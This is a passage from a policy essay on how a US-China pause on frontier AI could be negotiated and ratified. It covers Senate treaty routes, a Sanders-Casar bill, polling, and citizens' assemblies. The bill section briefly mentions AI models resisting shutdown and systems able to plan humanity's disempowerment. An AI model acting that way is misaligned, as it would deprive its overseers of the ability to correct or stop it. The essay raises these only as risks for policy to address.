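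Strict ratifiers can also help a negotiator. If Beijing would accept any pause of six months or more, an American negotiator could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything over eight, and so get a shorter pause than Beijing wanted. But both sides can use this tactic, and if both exaggerate what their ratifiers demand, they may miss an available deal.

Putnam distinguished a government that chooses to break a promise from one that makes a promise sincerely but cannot get it ratified. Inspectors cannot prevent the second problem. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 the year before against any agreement that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. The Senate would probably also oppose a pause that bound American laboratories but not Chinese ones.

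Foreign promises can also enlarge a win-set. Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States to let its oil prices rise. Each policy had supporters at home who were too weak to win alone, and the other country's concession helped them. In the same way, a senator who would never vote to stop American laboratories unilaterally might vote to stop them if Chinese laboratories had to stop on the same day.

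### Getting a pause through Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if everyone attends. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The next day, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats and allied independents had 54 Senate seats and Republicans had 44, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. Even if Democrats won both seats and all of them supported a pause, the treaty would need 11 Republican votes. Trump would also have to negotiate the treaty and send it to the Senate, and Congress cannot make him do either.

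The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption, so the elections were not a vote on AI. A Democrat who won Iowa or Kansas on the cost of living may be reluctant to use political capital to stop OpenAI.

A president can quickly make an executive agreement on his own authority, without the Senate, but his successor can cancel it just as quickly. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The senators were playing the two-level game themselves, by telling Iran that the American negotiator could not guarantee the United States would keep its commitments.

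A third route is for both chambers to approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. This needs only a majority in each chamber, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate unless Congress has set up a faster procedure, as it often does for trade. To reach 60 on the November count, Democrats would need four to six Republicans instead of 11 to 13.

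The legal form of the agreement should depend on the length of the pause. An executive agreement would suit a 90-day trial, because the trial would end before another president could cancel the agreement. For a ten-year pause, Beijing would reasonably want a treaty or a law. In either case, officials would need legal power to make private companies stop, and an executive agreement may not give them that power.

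### How public concern reaches Beijing

China also has a second level, but the public has a much smaller part in it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, but in practice it approves what the Communist Party's leaders have already decided. A Chinese negotiator therefore needs the approval of those leaders, who have to weigh the views of the security services, the industry ministry, provincial governments and firms such as DeepSeek.

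Ordinary people in China can complain through official hotlines, online posts and comments on draft rules. In April 2023 the government invited comments on draft rules for generative AI, and the version it adopted in July was milder, partly because it exempted research that companies had not yet offered to the public. Firms and academics probably influenced this change more than parents or workers did.

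Censorship in China limits what people can do together. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. Someone in Shanghai can therefore say that AI is dangerous but could not organise a march like the one in London. China's leaders still watch for discontent. They abandoned their strict Covid controls within weeks of the November 2022 protests, although the controls were failing anyway.

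Beijing could approve an agreement to pause in days, and no opposition party could block it. But few people outside the leadership could object if the leaders later abandoned it, and American senators would know that. Chinese diplomats can also cite public anger as a reason to refuse concessions, and China has no free press or independent elections that American negotiators could use to check the claim.

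### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

The pause would cover the most advanced AI development and last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set safety rules. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. According to Roll Call, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model. A company that evaded the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders,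 presents the bill as a way to hold OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to their earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

The bill's permanent ban has a serious drafting problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Models such as GPT-6 Astra arguably meet the first test already, so the ban might cover products that millions of people use. Common Dreams quotes a definition that is much harder to meet, because it requires AI to exceed people across "most domains". An inspector would need to know which definition is the law.

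The pause has no end date either, and the president would have a lot of control over it. A president who disliked it could appoint a department head to write lenient rules within weeks, while one who wanted it to continue could delay the rules for years.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" while Republicans still controlled Congress. The bill's sponsors had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won, and after the elections Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. The odds are still long. If the bill doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is harder than ratifying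 a treaty. The bill also divides people who worry about AI. Several laboratory employees endorsed it, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised its sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach".

An international pause would still need a domestic law that does some of what the bill does. Signing a treaty does not give the United States a regulator, inspectors or penalties for companies that keep training. If Congress had already created these, the Chinese government would have more reason to believe that American laboratories would stop. The bill also makes it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose.

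The law could also replace part of an agreement, because most of the leading laboratories are American and would have to stop whether or not anyone else signed. But Beijing would then have less reason to negotiate, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Congress could address their objection by making the pause depend on an equivalent Chinese limit, but the sponsors' summary contains no such condition.

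### What the polls found

The table covers several polls that asked Americans about the pace of AI. They include the Quinnipiac poll, an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress that Common Dreams reported. The others come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the Pew Research Center (2026).

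| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | What US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A pause until guardrails exist, plus a superintelligence ban | More than two-thirds agree |
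| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% want one |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, published October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Importance of the US leading in AI | 43% extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all |

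Support for stopping AI development ranges from 30% to more than two-thirds, mostly because the polls offered different alternatives. Quinnipiac, which found 30%, also let people choose slower development, and nearly half did. In the same poll, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Data for Progress, which found more than two-thirds, described the Sanders-Casar proposal and asked whether people agreed with it, so someone who would rather slow down could still say yes. The 30% is therefore closer to the share of Americans who prefer a stop, and the two-thirds is closer to the share who would accept one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

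Poll results on China also depend on how the question is asked. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who wanted both care and a lead had to choose one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* posed a similar choice, and most voters preferred stricter rules. Quinnipiac asked about the two aims separately. It found that 81% put safety ahead of staying in front, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China, so Trump and Sanders can each cite a majority from the same poll.

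The public also sees the AI race differently from the negotiators. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is, though many are unsure. The argument that a pause would give up an American lead may not persuade people who don't think the United States is ahead.

Opinion seems to have changed little over the summer of 2026, despite the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the comparison could hide small shifts. But a majority was already worried and Congress did not act, which matters for advocates who expect the next incident to create a majority for action.

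The poll's breakdown by party matters most for ratification. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. A Republican senator who voted for a pause would have some protection from a backlash among their own voters, though much less than a Democrat would.

Evidence from China is far thinner. In a spring 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, and people may answer cautiously where criticism carries risks. The question was also about products, and someone who likes a translation app could still want a limit on superintelligence. Respondents in Indonesia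 and Thailand were nearly as positive as those in China, so giving people in countries without laboratories a bigger say might weaken support for a pause.

A negotiator can't tell from the answers to these questions which terms to accept. Nobody asked people whether they would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, how they would feel about a fall in their retirement savings, or whether they would prefer a one-year pause to a ten-year one. Polls also give little indication of how much people care, and a senator can safely ignore a 64% majority if those people vote on food prices instead.

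### Four ways to bring citizens in

**Parliamentary observers.** In 1985 the Senate sent members of both parties to observe the nuclear arms talks in Geneva. They had no vote there, but they could question the American delegation and warn it about terms that colleagues would reject. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Sanders has this kind of agreement in mind when he compares Trump and Xi to Reagan and Gorbachev. Better relations with Moscow and a popular Republican president probably did more to win the vote than the observers did. Still, the arrangement is easy to set up, and a pause that needs the support of at least 11 Republican senators could benefit from having that many observe the talks. It would not help people whose parliaments are weak or whose governments are not part of the talks.

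**Seats for civil society.** Since 1919, each country in the International Labour Organization has sent two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its annual conference, and all four can vote separately. Negotiators could similarly reserve seats for unions, scientists and consumer groups, including some for countries without frontier AI laboratories. Choosing the groups would be difficult. The best-funded AI campaigns are American and British, so admitting any group that could afford to attend would leave other countries underrepresented. Some governments would also send organisations they control.

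**Citizens' assemblies.** Organisers usually invite people at random, then draw a smaller group from the volunteers to match the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and write recommendations. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, held a small version called the People's Panel on AI during the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Its 11 members, selected by lot to reflect the diversity of the population, attended public events around the summit, questioned speakers and deliberated over four days. They recommended, among other things, a global governing body for AI that included citizens, a continuing national conversation, and help for workers whose jobs would change. The panel showed that people with no background in the subject could follow it quickly. But it was too small to represent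 a country, and no government had promised to respond to its recommendations.

That last weakness has damaged much larger assemblies. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy after President Macron said he would pass them on "without filter". He then dropped or diluted many of them, and the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on a pause should therefore have a written mandate that says what it decides, when it reports and who must reply. It should be asked about values, such as how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, rather than asked to choose a compute cap.

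The global assembly that Landemore proposes would be harder to organise, but the 2021 Global Assembly on climate is a partial precedent. Its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, so most members came from Asia and Africa. Local groups recruited several people in each place, and a second lottery chose one of them. People without internet access or English took part through local hosts and interpreters. The national delegates at that year's climate summit had no obligation to act on the result and largely ignored it. An assembly on an AI pause could first decide what people outside the United States and China should receive in return for accepting a limit, since neither government has much reason to raise that subject.

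**Publishing drafts and evidence.** Governments could publish their negotiating aims at the start, the draft text before signing, and as much of the evidence as confidentiality allows. Publication reaches far more people than an assembly and lets outside experts find mistakes, such as a definition of a training run that a laboratory could evade. On its own, it mostly helps people with the time and expertise to read a technical treaty, including the laboratories' lawyers. Translations and plain summaries would make the treaty accessible to somewhat more people.

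### Secrecy, speed and consent

Diplomats have good reasons to negotiate in private. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage argued that representatives who bargain in public tend to take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty to their constituents, which makes talks more likely to break down. A Chinese official who offered early access for inspectors might look weak at home if the offer became public before the United States had offered anything in return. Publishing details of how inspectors find hidden chips would also help people hide them. And public debate tends to reduce choices about limits, durations and exemptions to slogans such as "stop AI" or "beat China".

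Secret talks can fail too, but later, after governments have put more work into them. From 2008 to 2010, the United States, the EU, Japan and several other governments negotiated an Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret. People learned about much of it from leaked drafts and suspected that it would lead to policing of the internet. The EU and most of its member states had already signed the agreement, but after large protests the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect. Some of the fears concerned provisions that were no longer in the text, and publishing it earlier might have calmed them.

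Negotiations can be partly secret and still give the public a say, because negotiators need secrecy mainly for offers and inspection methods, while the public needs to see the aims, the final terms and the main reasons for them. Senators from both parties could follow the confidential part. A rule that nobody signs until the full text has been public for 60 days would add only a short delay to negotiations over a ten-year pause.

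Such a rule would be too slow after a catastrophe, when leaders might have only days to stop a dangerous training run. They should be able to agree on a short emergency pause after consulting only those the law requires. The pause could expire after 90 days unless legislators voted to extend it, and assemblies in several countries could start work on the day it began. Legislators would then have heard, before voting, from people who had spent weeks studying the evidence and who neither owned shares in an AI lab nor had to run for election.
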